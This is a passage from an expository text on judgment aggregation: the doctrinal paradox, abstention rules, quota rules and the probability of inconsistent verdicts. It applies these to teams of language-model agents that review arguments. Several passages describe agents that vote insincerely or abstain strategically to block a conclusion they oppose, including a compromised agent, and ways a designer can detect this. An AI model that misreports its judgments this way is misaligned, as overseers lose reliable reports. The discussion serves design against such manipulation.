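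Endriss and colleagues studied how hard it is to check in advance that no combination of votes on an agenda can produce an inconsistent result. Majority voting in an odd-sized group of three or more guarantees this only if no minimal inconsistent set on the agenda contains more than two propositions. Even an argument with two steps and a conclusion fails this test. For a team that reviews arguments, checking the actual votes is therefore more useful than checking the agenda.

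A high quota stops different voting orders from giving opposite answers, but the order can still determine whether the group answers at all. In the earlier example of 100 agents, all ten steps meet the quota but the conclusion does not. That team accepts the conclusion by inference if it votes on the steps first, but leaves it open if it votes on the conclusion first.

Under the veto rule, merging steps that must all hold never changes the outcome, because everyone accepts the merged step exactly when everyone accepts each part. But merging questions with "or" can change it. Every member of the tenure committee thinks that the candidate is good at teaching or at research, so the merged question passes unanimously, while the separate questions both fail.

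## Abstention and incomplete judgments in premise votes

A tenure committee member who has read none of the candidate's papers may prefer to abstain on the research, and a divided committee may prefer to leave the question open. Most of the theorems so far rule out both because they assume complete judgment sets. Gärdenfors (2006), in *A Representation Theorem for Voting with Logical Consequences*, called completeness a "strong and unnatural assumption" for a group and asked which voting rules become available without it.

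He kept a weaker requirement, that the group's judgments be *deductively closed*. If the propositions a group accepts together imply another proposition on the agenda, the group must accept that one too. A committee that accepts that a candidate's teaching and research are both good must therefore accept tenure, but a committee is also allowed to accept nothing.

### Oligarchies instead of dictators

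Letting the group leave propositions open adds only a little freedom. An *oligarchy* is a rule under which the group accepts a proposition exactly when every member of a fixed subgroup, the oligarchs, accepts it. If members 1 and 2 are the oligarchs of the tenure committee, the committee accepts that the teaching is good, because both think so, and leaves the research and tenure open, because they disagree about both. Member 3's opinions have no effect. An oligarchy of one is a dictatorship, and an oligarchy of everyone is the unanimity rule.

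Gärdenfors showed how such a subgroup arises. Call a set of members decisive if the group accepts whatever they all accept. Suppose members 1 and 2 are decisive together, members 1 and 3 are too, and only member 1 accepts some proposition *x*. Take an unrelated proposition *y* that member 2 accepts and member 3 rejects. Members 1 and 2 both accept "*x* or *y*", and members 1 and 3 both accept "*x* or not *y*". The group must accept both statements, which together imply *x*, so it must accept *x*. By independence, opinions about *y* cannot affect the group's answer on *x*, so member 1 is decisive alone.

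The overlap of any two decisive sets is therefore decisive, and there is a smallest decisive set. In the earlier proof, this set could contain only one person, the dictator, because the group had to take a side whenever two members of the set disagreed. A group that may abstain doesn't have to, so the set can contain several people.

Gärdenfors's proof assumes an infinite agenda, so that an unrelated *y* is always available, and his result allows the group to accept more than the oligarchs agree on. Dietrich and List (2006), in *Judgment aggregation without full rationality*, removed both limitations. They considered rules that work for every profile of complete and consistent judgment sets, satisfy independence and deductive closure, and adopt any judgment set that all members share. If the agenda is totally blocked and even-number-negatable, the two properties that make every such rule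 a dictatorship when group judgments must be complete, then the only such rules are oligarchies. Unanimity rule is the only one of these that treats all members equally.

Independence alone does not produce an oligarchy on the tenure agenda, because that agenda isn't totally blocked. The veto rule, for example, meets the conditions without being an oligarchy, but it sets different standards for yes and no. If the committee must use the same standard for every proposition, only oligarchies meet the conditions.

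Dietrich and List prove that oligarchies remain the only possible rules when members can also abstain, even if the group's answer on a proposition may depend on both who accepts it and who rejects it. In *Aggregation of binary evaluations with abstentions*, Dokow and Holzman (2010) show in a more general model that the conditions that lead to dictatorship without abstentions lead to oligarchy when abstentions are allowed.

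One of Dietrich and List's applications is deciding who belongs to a social group when at least one person does and at least one does not. Agents looking for the faults in a failed argument have the same problem if they know that at least one step is bad and at least one is sound. With three or more steps, only an oligarchy meets the conditions. If every step might be bad, the team can also treat a step as faulty unless all the oligarchs call it sound.

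Dietrich and List conclude that a group must relax deductive closure or, "perhaps better", give up independence. Premise-based voting gives up independence only for the conclusion, which suits a team of specialists. Suppose that ten agents each judge only the step they understand, and accept it. Every step passes by a majority of the votes cast, so the team accepts the argument, although no agent has judged all of it. Under conclusion-based voting, all ten would have to abstain.

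### Ways to count an abstention

Counting only the votes cast gives each specialist full control of a step, and other ways of counting have different effects. Suppose that five agents vote on a step, and that two of the first four vote yes, one votes no and one abstains. The result then depends on the fifth agent and the rule:

| The step passes if there are | Fifth agent votes yes | Fifth agent abstains | Fifth agent votes no |
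|---|---|---|---|
| More yes votes than no votes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| At least three yes votes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| At least two more yes votes than no votes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| More yes votes than no votes, and at least four votes cast | Passes | Fails | Fails |

Terzopoulou (2020), in *Quota Rules for Incomplete Judgments*, sorts quota rules by whether they require a fixed number of yes votes, a fixed lead of yes over no, or a threshold that varies with the number of votes cast. Procedural decisions in the United Nations Security Council require a fixed number, nine yes votes from its fifteen members. A simple majority of votes cast requires a fixed lead of one. A quorum, or minimum number of votes cast, makes the threshold vary.

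Abstentions do not prevent the discursive dilemma. In Terzopoulou's example, a college board votes on whether to buy fruit from farm A, whether to buy it from farm B, and whether to offer fruit at all. The two farms are the only suppliers. Eighty percent of the board reject farm B and abstain on the other two questions. The remaining 20 percent reject farm A, accept farm B and want to offer fruit. Counting only the votes cast, the board unanimously approves offering fruit but also rejects farm A unanimously and farm B by four to one, which leaves it with no supplier.

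Abstentions can make the problem worse. If everyone answers every question, two incompatible claims cannot both win a majority. But suppose agents 1 and 3 accept that a loop runs at most ten times and abstain on whether it runs more than twenty times, while agent 2 rejects the first claim and accepts the second. If only the votes cast count, the first claim passes two to one and the second passes one to zero. Requiring a majority of all members would prevent this, since any two such majorities share a member, who would have to accept both claims.

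### When silence works as well as a lie

A member may believe a step but want it to fail because it supports a conclusion the member opposes. The step passes if yes votes outnumber no votes. Let *D* be the lead of yes over no among the other members. The step passes when *D* is at least 0 if this member votes yes, at least 1 if the member abstains, and at least 2 if the member votes no. Compared with voting yes, abstaining therefore defeats the step only when *D* = 0, while a false no vote also defeats it when *D* = 1.

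*D* is even when an even number of the others vote, as when everyone else votes in an odd-sized group. It then can't be 1, so abstaining has the same effect as a false no. For example, member 3 of the tenure committee can block tenure by abstaining on the research, which ties that premise at one vote each. When an odd number of the others vote, *D* can't be 0, so abstaining can't defeat the step but a false no can. If ties pass, the two cases swap.

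Under a rule that requires a fixed number of yes votes, abstaining and voting no have the same effect on whether a step passes, because neither adds a yes. They differ only if the group can also accept the step's negation, since only a no vote counts towards that.

With a quorum, an agent can sometimes block a step by abstaining when an insincere no vote would not. Suppose three of five agents vote yes, one abstains, and the quorum is four votes cast. If the fifth agent votes no, it completes the quorum and the step passes by three to one. If it abstains, the step fails.

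The next table gives the probability that a step passes in a team of three if each of the other two agents independently votes yes with probability 0.6, votes no with probability 0.2 and abstains with probability 0.2:

| Rule | Third agent votes yes | Third agent abstains | Third agent votes no |
|---|---|---|---|
| More yes votes than no votes | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| At least two yes votes | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
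| More yes votes than no votes, and all three vote | 0.60 | 0 | 0.36 |

Under the first rule, abstaining achieves a little over half of what a false no achieves. Under the third, it always blocks the step.

Terzopoulou proves that a quota rule is immune to manipulation exactly when it requires a fixed number of yes votes or a fixed lead of yes votes over no votes, which rules out quorums. In her example, a college president opposes a proposal about fruit. The quorum is 21 of the 100 board members, and the only other 20 voters all support the proposal. If she voted no, the quorum would be met and the proposal would pass 20 to 1, so she abstains.

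Her theorem covers members who want the group's answer on a question to match their own. It doesn't cover a member who believes a premise but rejects or skips it to defeat the conclusion, or one who has no opinion on a question and invents one. Language-model agents could easily invent opinions without any strategic motive if their instructions demand an answer to every step.

### Weighting partial answers

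An agent that judges only one step may judge it more accurately than an agent that judges every step. Terzopoulou and Endriss (2019), in *Optimal Truth-Tracking Rules for the Aggregation of Incomplete Judgments*, study a question with two premises, where an agent can evaluate one premise fairly accurately or both less accurately. In their example, three professors have one day to assess a candidate's two papers. Professor 1 reads only the first paper and finds it excellent. Professors 2 and 3 read both and disagree with professor 1 about the first.

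Suppose the professors err independently and the paper is as likely to be excellent as not. If professor 1 is right 90 percent of the time, the odds for professor 1's judgment alone are 9 to 1. If the other two both disagree and are each right 70 percent of the time, the odds for their judgment are (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4 to 1, so the committee should side with professor 1. If they are each right 80 percent of the time, their odds are 16 to 1 and the committee should side with them. At 75 percent, the two sides are equally likely to be right.

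A program that does not know how accurate the agents are might instead weight each agent's votes by the number of questions it answered. Terzopoulou and Endriss, in *Aggregating Incomplete Pairwise Preferences by Weight*, study such weights for members who compare only some pairs of options. They show that a rule satisfying a restricted form of majority rule must use constant weights, so each comparison counts the same on a short ballot as on a long one.

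Giving more weight to agents that judge fewer steps also rewards abstention. Suppose each agent's weight on a step is one divided by the number of steps it judges. An agent that votes no on one step of ten and skips the others has a weight of 1 on that step. Nine agents that judge all ten steps and accept this one have a combined weight of only 0.9, so the step is rejected.

### Hiding the other votes

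A member often doesn't know how the others will vote. Terzopoulou and Endriss, in *Strategyproof judgment aggregation under partial information*, study premise-based voting on arguments that need every premise. They assume that members lie only if, given what they know, lying might help them and cannot hurt them. Hiding the other votes doesn't stop members who care only about the conclusion from lying, since those who oppose it can still safely vote no on every premise. It also makes no difference to members who care equally about every question, since they have no reason to lie even when they know the other votes.

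Secrecy does matter for members who care first about the conclusion and then about how many premises the group judges as they do. They can manipulate the rule when they know all the votes, but hiding the votes on just two premises from them is enough to prevent this. Suppose a member opposes the conclusion and considers voting no on a premise they believe. For all the member knows, another premise will fail anyway. The lie would then leave the conclusion unchanged, but it could make the group reject a premise the member believes. Abstaining on a premise the member believes is risky for the same reason.

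Secrecy also helps protect global plurality from manipulation. In a group of more than seven members who know nothing about each other's votes and always prefer outcomes closer to their own judgments, no member can tell a lie that might improve the outcome for them without risking a worse one. But Terzopoulou and Endriss show that even without knowing the others' votes, members can manipulate a rule that picks the submitted judgment set closest on average to all the others.

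A designer can easily hide votes by collecting every agent's judgments before showing any of them. Hiding votes may deter an agent that cares somewhat about accurate findings, but it doesn't stop a compromised agent that wants only to block the conclusion.

### Honest doubt and strategic silence

Members also abstain for good reasons. *Aggregating Information by Voting* (McMurray, 2013) analyses elections in which voters all want the right outcome but have information of different quality. In equilibrium, some voters ignore their own information and abstain, leaving the decision to better-informed voters.

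A reviewer can check a false no on a sound step by examining the step and asking the agent for its objection. Examining the step cannot expose a strategic abstention, because the agent has made no claim about the step. The reviewer would need evidence that the agent could have judged it. Strategic abstention may also improve an agent's record, because a program that scores accuracy only on votes cast will count false noes as errors but ignore abstentions.

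Repeated tests can provide some evidence of whether an agent abstains out of doubt. A designer could put the same step into an argument whose conclusion the agent has no reason to oppose, and compare how often it abstains. If the agent judges the step there but repeatedly abstains when the verdict matters to it, doubt is probably not the reason. A single abstention isn't enough to show this, because a model's answers vary from one run to the next.

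The reason for an abstention affects what the program should do about it:

- A specialist's silence is predictable, so the designer can decide in advance which agents must vote on which steps. A rule that needs three yes votes will otherwise reject every step that only two agents can judge.
- When an agent reaches its length limit before it has judged every step, the later steps lose votes for a reason unrelated to their quality. The program can run the agent again on those steps, provided that it records missing output separately from a stated "unsure".
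- When an agent says it is unsure, much depends on how confident it must be before it votes. Two equally informed agents may vote on different numbers of steps if their thresholds differ.

### Quorums and defaults

If the team must reach a verdict, the program needs a default for steps that remain undecided. Treating them as failed lets a member block an argument by abstaining, as member 3 did with the research, while treating them as passed helps a member who wants a bad argument accepted. Suppose one agent misses a flaw and votes yes, another sees it and votes no, and a third sees it but wants the argument to pass. The third agent only has to abstain if ties pass, but if ties fail, it has to vote yes on a step it knows is wrong, and a reviewer could later hold that vote against it.

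For a team that checks proofs or code, it is usually safer to treat undecided steps as failed. Some institutions do the opposite. When the Council of the European Union must decide unanimously, an abstention has the effect of a yes, so a government can let a measure pass without endorsing it.

Designers can often ensure that enough agents take part by requiring a fixed number of yes votes instead of a quorum. In a team of five, "more yes than no, with at least four votes cast" and "at least three yes votes" give different results only when three agents vote yes and the other two abstain. The first rule then rejects the step, although it would pass the step if one of the abstainers voted no. The second rule passes the step in both cases.

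The program could also replace each agent that abstains until it has three votes. In the team of three described above, an agent that votes accepts the step 75 percent of the time (0.6 out of 0.8). With replacements, an honest yes from the third agent gives the step a 0.94 chance of passing. A false no lowers this to 0.56, while abstaining lowers it only to 0.84 because another agent votes instead. But if agents abstain because a step is hard, the program will keep asking until it finds agents that are willing to guess.

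## Calculations of how often the paradox occurs

The simplest estimate of how often the paradox occurs treats every profile as equally likely. Majority voting gives contradictory results on six of the tenure committee's 64 profiles, those in which one member accepts both premises, one accepts only the teaching and one accepts only the research. The probability is therefore 6/64, or about 9 percent.

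Members of a real committee rarely find every judgment set equally plausible. In the working paper *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (2001, later revised), List lets each judgment set have its own probability. He assumes that all members share the same four probabilities and form their judgments independently. With three members, the probability of the paradox is then six times the product of the probabilities of the three judgment sets it requires. Its maximum is 2/9, about 22 percent, when each of the three has probability 1/3.

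Larger groups can do much worse. These are some of List's figures, rounded:

| Accepts both premises | Only teaching | Only research | Neither | 3 members | 11 members | 101 members | 1,501 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.71 | over 0.99 |
| 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
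| 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.16 | under 0.01 |

As a group grows, the share of its members who hold each judgment set approaches the probability that a member holds it. The probability of the paradox therefore tends to one if a member has a better than even chance of accepting each premise but a less than even chance of accepting both. It tends to zero if a member has a better than even chance of accepting both, or of rejecting one particular premise. In the first row, a member has an exactly even chance of accepting each premise. A majority accepts each premise half the time, independently of the other, and almost always rejects the conclusion, so the limit is one quarter.

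The third and fourth rows have opposite limits, although their probabilities differ by only two points. Their values are nearly the same at 11 members, and neither is close to its limit even at 1,501. The limits therefore poorly predict how often the paradox occurs in a team of three or eleven agents.

The estimate also depends on what we treat as equally likely. The number of members who hold each of the four judgment sets is enough to detect the paradox, as *The doctrinal paradox* (2018) shows with a committee of seven. Instead of treating every profile as equally likely, which theorists call *impartial culture*, we could therefore treat every combination of these four numbers as equally likely, which they call *impartial anonymous culture*. Three members can divide among the four judgment sets in 20 ways, only one of which produces the paradox, so the estimate falls from 9 percent to 5.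 In very large groups it falls from 25 percent to 12.5. The published version of List's paper, *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions* (2005), covers both assumptions.

### True premises and false ones

List then assumes that each premise is in fact true or false, and that each member has a probability above one half of judging each one correctly. When both premises are true, the paradox becomes near certain in large groups if this probability is below about 0.71 (the square root of one half). Above 0.71, the paradox disappears because most members accept both premises.

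If either premise is false, the paradox disappears in large groups, even when members are only modestly accurate, because a majority rejects the false premise. The paradox therefore mainly affects good candidates and sound arguments, where the group can vote correctly on the steps but wrongly on the conclusion.

List uses this result to compare the paradox with Condorcet's, in which majorities prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x. If three voters rank three options and all rankings are equally likely, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings produce such a cycle, or about 6 percent. But when one option is correct and voters are even slightly more likely to rank it first than either of the others, the probability of a cycle tends to zero as the group grows.

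A slight lean towards the truth among voters therefore rules out a cycle, because the correct option wins a majority against each rival, but it can produce the discursive dilemma. When two premises are both true, each gets a majority, but little more than a quarter of voters may accept both.

Cycles also need a more specific pattern of opinion than the discursive dilemma, which needs only a small shift from "neither" to "both" in the first row of the table. In large groups, cycles become near certain only if x-y-z, y-z-x and z-x-y are all more common than their reverses, or all less common, and none of the three differences in frequency exceeds the other two combined.

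List supports the comparison by citing a study by Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker of a 1990 referendum in California. Voters passed two of three related environmental propositions and rejected the third, but fewer than 6 percent of the sampled voters chose that combination. Nobody voted on a conclusion that depended on all three, so this shows only that a precondition for the paradox occurs. List also acknowledges that comparing the mathematical conditions cannot settle which paradox is more common in practice. His comparison assumes that both premises are true, and if one is false, both paradoxes become rare.

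### The effect of more premises

Suppose an argument has *k* steps and is sound if and only if they all hold. Suppose also that each member accepts each step with probability *p*, independently of the other members and steps. Let *M*(*x*) be the probability that a majority votes yes when each member votes yes with probability *x*.

All *k* steps pass with probability *M*(*p*)^*k*. A member accepts the conclusion with probability *p*^*k*, so it wins a majority with probability *M*(*p*^*k*). Whenever it does, the same majority carries every step. The paradox occurs in the remaining cases in which all the steps pass:

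probability of the paradox = *M*(*p*)^*k* − *M*(*p*^*k*)

With three members, two steps and *p* = 1/2, this gives 16/64 − 10/64 = 6/64, as before.

In large groups, every step passes if *p* is above one half, but the conclusion fails if *p*^*k* is below one half. The paradox then becomes near certain. The number of steps this takes depends on *p*:

| Probability of accepting each step | Steps needed | Probability of accepting them all |
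|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 0.48 |
| 0.95 | 14 | 0.49 |
| 0.99 | 69 | just under 0.50 |

To avoid the paradox on a sound argument, a large group's members must be right about each step more than 93 percent of the time if there are ten steps, and more than 99.3 percent if there are a hundred. These figures assume that the steps are equally hard. In general, the product of the probabilities must stay above one half, so one doubtful step can be enough to cause the paradox. If members accept nine steps with probability 0.99 and a tenth with probability 0.54, the product is 0.49.

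At exactly *p* = 1/2, adding steps instead makes the paradox less likely. Each step passes half the time, so all *k* pass with probability 1/2^*k*, and the conclusion almost never wins a majority. The probability of the paradox in a large group therefore tends to 1/4 with two steps, 1/16 with four and about 1/1,000 with ten.

The jump in the probability of the paradox when *p* rises above 1/2 matters only for very large groups. With four steps and *p* = 0.51, the probability is about 0.11 for 101 members and 0.91 for 10,001.

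The formula gives these probabilities for small groups:

| Probability of accepting each step | Steps | 3 members | 5 members | 9 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 10 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
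| 0.9 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

At *p* = 0.9, adding agents makes the paradox more common with ten steps, but it is rare with two.

For a small team, the paradox becomes less common again once the chain is long enough, because the majority is then likely to reject at least one step. For three agents with *p* = 0.9, the probability of the paradox peaks at 0.54 with 16 steps and then falls.

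If one of the ten steps is flawed, the paradox is much less common. Suppose each agent accepts the flawed step with probability 0.3 and each of the others with probability 0.9. With three agents, the probability of the paradox is then 0.13, compared with 0.47 for the sound argument. With nine agents, it is 0.10, compared with 0.82.

If yes and no are swapped, these results also apply to a verdict that needs only one of its premises to be true. In the retrial case, the paradox is therefore most common when neither ground for a retrial holds.

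### An adversary who chooses the members' tendencies

List's model gives every member the same probabilities. Liu and Xia (2022), in *The Semi-random Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradoxes*, let the probabilities differ between members. They use semi-random analysis, also known as smoothed analysis, which combines a worst case chosen by an adversary with random noise that the adversary can't control.

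The model starts with a list of possible tendencies, each of which assigns a probability to every judgment set. An adversary who wants to produce the paradox gives each member one tendency from the list, and several members may have the same one. Each member then independently draws a judgment set with the probabilities given by that tendency. A second calculation assumes that whoever assigns the tendencies wants to avoid the paradox. Together, the two calculations give the highest and lowest probabilities of the paradox that any assignment from the list can produce.

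Liu and Xia prove that, as the number of members *n* grows, the highest probability behaves in one of four ways. The first condition in the table that holds decides which:

| Probability of the paradox | Condition |
|---|---|
| Zero | No combination of votes in a group of that size produces the paradox |
| Shrinks exponentially | Every average of the listed tendencies gives consistent group answers, however any ties break |
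| Shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* | The conclusion merely repeats or denies one premise, and the quotas for the two match |
| Does not shrink to zero | Any other case |

The lowest probability follows the same table, except that the second row requires only one average with consistent answers. The theorem covers any number of premises, any connection rule and any quotas, but it requires every tendency on the list to give every judgment set at least some minimum probability.

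The third row covers cases in which the paradox occurs only if a vote is exactly tied. Suppose a group votes on a premise and on a conclusion that repeats it, and a tie counts as yes for the premise and no for the conclusion. The two results then contradict each other whenever the vote is tied, which can happen only in a group with an even number of members. If each member is equally likely to vote yes or no, this happens about 8 percent of the time with 100 members and 4 percent with 400.

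The third row never applies to an argument that needs two or more steps. With majority voting and at least three members, the highest probability of the paradox either shrinks exponentially as the team grows or does not shrink to zero. It shrinks exponentially only if, under every average of the tendencies, some step has less than half the support or the conclusion has more than half.

Mixing language models can produce the paradox even when each model alone would almost never produce it. Suppose that one model accepts step one of a sound argument with probability 0.95 and step two with probability 0.4, while another model does the reverse. A large team built from either model alone almost always rejects one step along with the conclusion, so its votes are consistent. In a team with equal numbers of both, an average of 67.5 percent of the agents accept each step, but only 38 percent accept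 the whole argument. A majority vote therefore tends to accept both steps and reject the conclusion, and the probability of this result approaches 1 as the team grows.

Liu and Xia tested the theorem on synthetic data, with a million random trials for each assignment of tendencies to group members. One example used two tendencies for a two-premise question. The first made all four judgment sets equally likely, and the second gave a probability of 0.04 to rejecting both premises and 0.32 to each of the other three sets. Across the assignments, neither the highest nor the lowest probability of the paradox shrank to zero as groups grew towards 100 members. In another example, members accepted both premises with probability 0.64 or 0.7, and the paradox became exponentially rarer as groups grew.

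The simulations match the theorem, but they can't show which tendencies real members have. The theorem also describes only how the probability of the paradox changes with group size, so a constant rate could mean that the paradox occurs in nearly every large group or in one out of a hundred.

### What the models leave out

*Errors that agents share.* The adversary in Liu and Xia's model can give several agents the same tendency, but each agent still draws its votes independently. Copies of one AI model might instead make the same mistake on the same argument. Suppose that three agents give identical judgments on half of all ten-step sound arguments and judge independently, with *p* = 0.9, on the rest. The paradox can't occur when their judgments are identical, so its overall probability falls from 0.47 to 0.24.

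Agents can also err together because some arguments are harder than others, so an estimate based only on their average acceptance rate can be too low for short arguments and too high for long ones. Suppose that nine agents accept every step of half the arguments, and accept each step of the other half with probability 0.8. Their average is 0.9. For four-step arguments, the table gives 0.16 at this average. But the paradox occurs in 0.64 of the harder arguments and none of the easier ones, so the true figure is 0.32. For ten-step arguments, the table gives 0.82, but the true figure is 0.41.

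List points out that his results about accuracy rely heavily on each member judging each premise independently of the other. If a member who is right about one premise is always right about the other, everyone accepts both or neither, and the paradox disappears.

Reasoning steps may often depend on one another in this way, because later steps build on earlier ones. If every agent that rejects a step also rejects all the steps after it, we can order the agents by how many steps they accept. The agents are then unidimensionally aligned, so the majority's judgments can't contradict one another. If the agents instead judge each step on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, their votes may be closer to independent.

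Other instructions make the paradox more likely. Suppose a designer tells three agents to find the weakest step in a ten-step argument, and each rejects one step at random and accepts the other nine. Each agent accepts each step with probability 0.9, as in the table, but none accepts the whole argument. The paradox occurs whenever they reject three different steps, so its probability is 0.72 instead of 0.47.

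Both models assume that every member is consistent, meaning that their answer follows from their votes on the steps. List says that excluding inconsistent members makes group inconsistency less likely, so his estimates should be too low if anything. For language models, the estimates may instead be too high, because an agent can reject a step and still vote for the answer. This gives the answer more support than *p*^*k* and makes a conflict with the step votes less common.

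If discussion before the vote brings agents to the same judgment set, the paradox disappears. But agents may instead adopt the majority's view on each question separately. If the members of the tenure committee did this, each would believe that the candidate is good at teaching and research but does not deserve tenure. *Probability of Inconsistencies in Theory Revision* (2014) studies a similar problem, in which agents revise linked beliefs in response to one another's views, and calculates, for both odd and even numbers of agents, how often the result is inconsistent.

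Discussion that makes agents more accurate can also make the paradox more common. With nine agents and a sound four-step argument, raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.8 increases the probability of the paradox from 0.06 to 0.64. Raising *p* further to 0.9 lowers that probability to 0.16.

### Data that would test the estimates

Liu and Xia say that the lack of datasets has limited empirical work, partly because bodies such as courts decide rarely and in private. Teams of agents don't have this problem, since a designer can run them on the same argument hundreds of times. The designer needs to record each agent's vote on every step and on the conclusion, for arguments that experts have already marked as sound or flawed. If the agents discuss the argument, the program should collect their votes before and after the discussion.

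A designer could first compare how often the paradox occurs with how often the formula predicts it from the agents' acceptance rates. If the two differ, shuffling the votes can help explain why. For each step of an argument, a program randomly reassigns the votes among the agents, which keeps the step's total the same but removes any link between one agent's votes on different steps. The program then works out each agent's verdict from the shuffled votes and, separately, from the original votes. If the paradox is more common with the shuffled votes, the agents' judgments on different steps tend to go together, and the formula overestimates how often the paradox occurs for that reason.

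Repeated runs can reveal shared errors. If two agents judge independently, their votes on the same step of the same argument should agree about as often as their separate acceptance rates for that step predict. Calculating those rates for each argument, instead of averaging over all of them, distinguishes copying between agents from differences in how difficult the arguments are.

A test with 200 arguments can distinguish the 0.47 that the formula predicts for three agents from the 0.24 in the example of shared errors, because the margin of error on an observed frequency near one half is about seven percentage points either way.

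## Calculations of which procedure finds the truth more often

When a verdict requires every premise, premise-based and conclusion-based voting disagree only in the doctrinal paradox, where premise-based voting accepts the conclusion and conclusion-based voting rejects it. Premise-based voting is then right if all the premises are true, and conclusion-based voting is right otherwise. Premise-based voting therefore finds the truth more often if the premises are all true in more than half of these disagreements, and less often if they are all true in fewer than half.

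### Condorcet's jury theorem

These calculations usually start from a theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Suppose that an odd number of voters answer a yes-or-no question that has a right answer, and that each voter is right with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. If *p* is above one half, a majority vote is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as the group grows.

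If three voters are each independently right with probability *p*, their majority is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), the chance that all three are right plus the chance that exactly two are. If *p* is 0.7, this is 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784. A majority of eleven such voters is right 92 percent of the time. If *p* is below one half, the majority is right less often than a single voter, and larger groups do worse. Three voters who are each right 40 percent of the time produce a correct majority 35 percent of the time.

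*Democracy and Argument*, a short version of Bovens and Rabinowicz's 2006 paper, notes that the theorem still holds when voters differ in accuracy, as long as their average is above one half, and when they follow opinion leaders, as long as the influence is not too strong. The theorem applies only to questions with a right answer, so it does not cover votes that only collect preferences.

### Three voters and two premises

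Suppose that each member of the tenure committee judges each premise correctly with probability 0.7, and that no judgment affects any other. If the candidate is good at both teaching and research, each premise passes with probability 0.784, so premise-based voting grants tenure with probability 0.784² = 0.61. Under conclusion-based voting, a member votes for tenure only after judging both premises correctly, which has probability 0.49. A majority does so with probability 0.485. The same method covers the other cases:

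| The candidate is good at | Premise-based voting grants tenure | Conclusion-based voting grants tenure |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching and research | 0.61 | 0.485 |
| Only one of them | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.02 |

When a candidate deserves tenure, conclusion-based voting is slightly less likely to grant it than one member deciding alone, who would do so with probability 0.49. Each member is more likely than not to reach the wrong conclusion, so a majority vote makes the error more likely.

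Premise-based voting misses fewer deserving candidates than conclusion-based voting but grants tenure to more undeserving ones. If each premise is true half the time, independently of the other, only a quarter of candidates deserve tenure. Premise-based voting is then right 80.7 percent of the time and conclusion-based voting 80.9 percent.

The two procedures are almost equally accurate because the votes barely favor either decision when the procedures disagree. In a committee of three, they disagree only when each premise has two yes votes and one no vote. The members are equally reliable, so one yes cancels the no, and the remaining yes gives each premise a 0.7 probability of being true. Both are true with probability 0.49, so denying tenure is very slightly the better bet. Granting it would be better if the members' accuracy were above 0.71.

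### When conclusion-based voting is more accurate

Bovens and Rabinowicz vary three things: the number of voters, their accuracy, and the probability that each premise is true. Premise-based voting gives the right verdict more often over most of the range. Conclusion-based voting tends to win when the group is small, its members are not very accurate and the premises are rarely true. Their formulas give these break-even points:

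| Members' accuracy on each premise | 3 voters: conclusion-based voting is better if each premise is true less often than | 11 voters: conclusion-based voting is better if each premise is true less often than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 62% | 48% |
| 0.7 | 51% | 26% |
| 0.8 | 38% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 21% | 3% |

Conclusion-based voting does better in these cases partly because members can reach the right vote by luck. Suppose the candidate is good at research but not at teaching. A member can correctly oppose tenure after judging both premises correctly (probability 0.49), after correctly rejecting the teaching but wrongly rejecting the research (0.21), or after getting both premises wrong (0.09). This kind of luck is impossible when the candidate deserves tenure, because any mistake about a premise then leads to the wrong vote.

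Bovens and Rabinowicz therefore separate reaching the right verdict from reaching it for the right reasons. Under premise-based voting, the reasons are right if the majority is right about each premise. Under conclusion-based voting, they are right if a majority of members are each right about both premises. Premise-based voting never does worse on this standard, because a majority that is right about both premises is also a majority on each one. In the committee of three, it reaches the right verdict for the right reasons with probability 0.61, compared with 0.485 for conclusion-based voting, whatever the candidate's merits. For a candidate who is good at only one thing, conclusion-based voting gives the right verdict 89 percent of the time, but in 40 of those 89 percentage points, most members were wrong about at least one premise.

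Whether that matters depends on what the group wants. A group that wants the public reasons Pettit asks for has grounds to prefer premise-based voting. Bovens and Rabinowicz point out that philosophers who define knowledge as true belief from a reliable method might prefer conclusion-based voting wherever it is more reliable. For a team of agents, the reasons clearly matter if someone will use the votes on each step to repair a flawed argument, but they matter less if the team only has to accept or reject the argument.

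List calculated that in very large groups whose members vote honestly, premise-based voting is almost certain to reach the right verdict for the right reasons, as long as members are right about each premise more than half of the time. Conclusion-based voting does equally well only if members' accuracy on each premise is above 0.71, the level above which the paradox disappears. Below that, it is almost always right when a premise is false, though not for the right reasons, and almost always wrong when both premises are true.

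The results reverse when any one premise is enough to establish the conclusion. In the retrial case, premise-based voting is at least as accurate as conclusion-based voting if neither ground for a retrial holds, and conclusion-based voting is at least as accurate if one or both hold.

These comparisons, like the estimates of how often the paradox occurs, assume that members judge each premise independently of the others. The assumption fails in the standard contract case, where a judge who finds that there was no contract can hardly find that the defendant broke it, so the two procedures always agree.

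### Weighing missed and false acceptances

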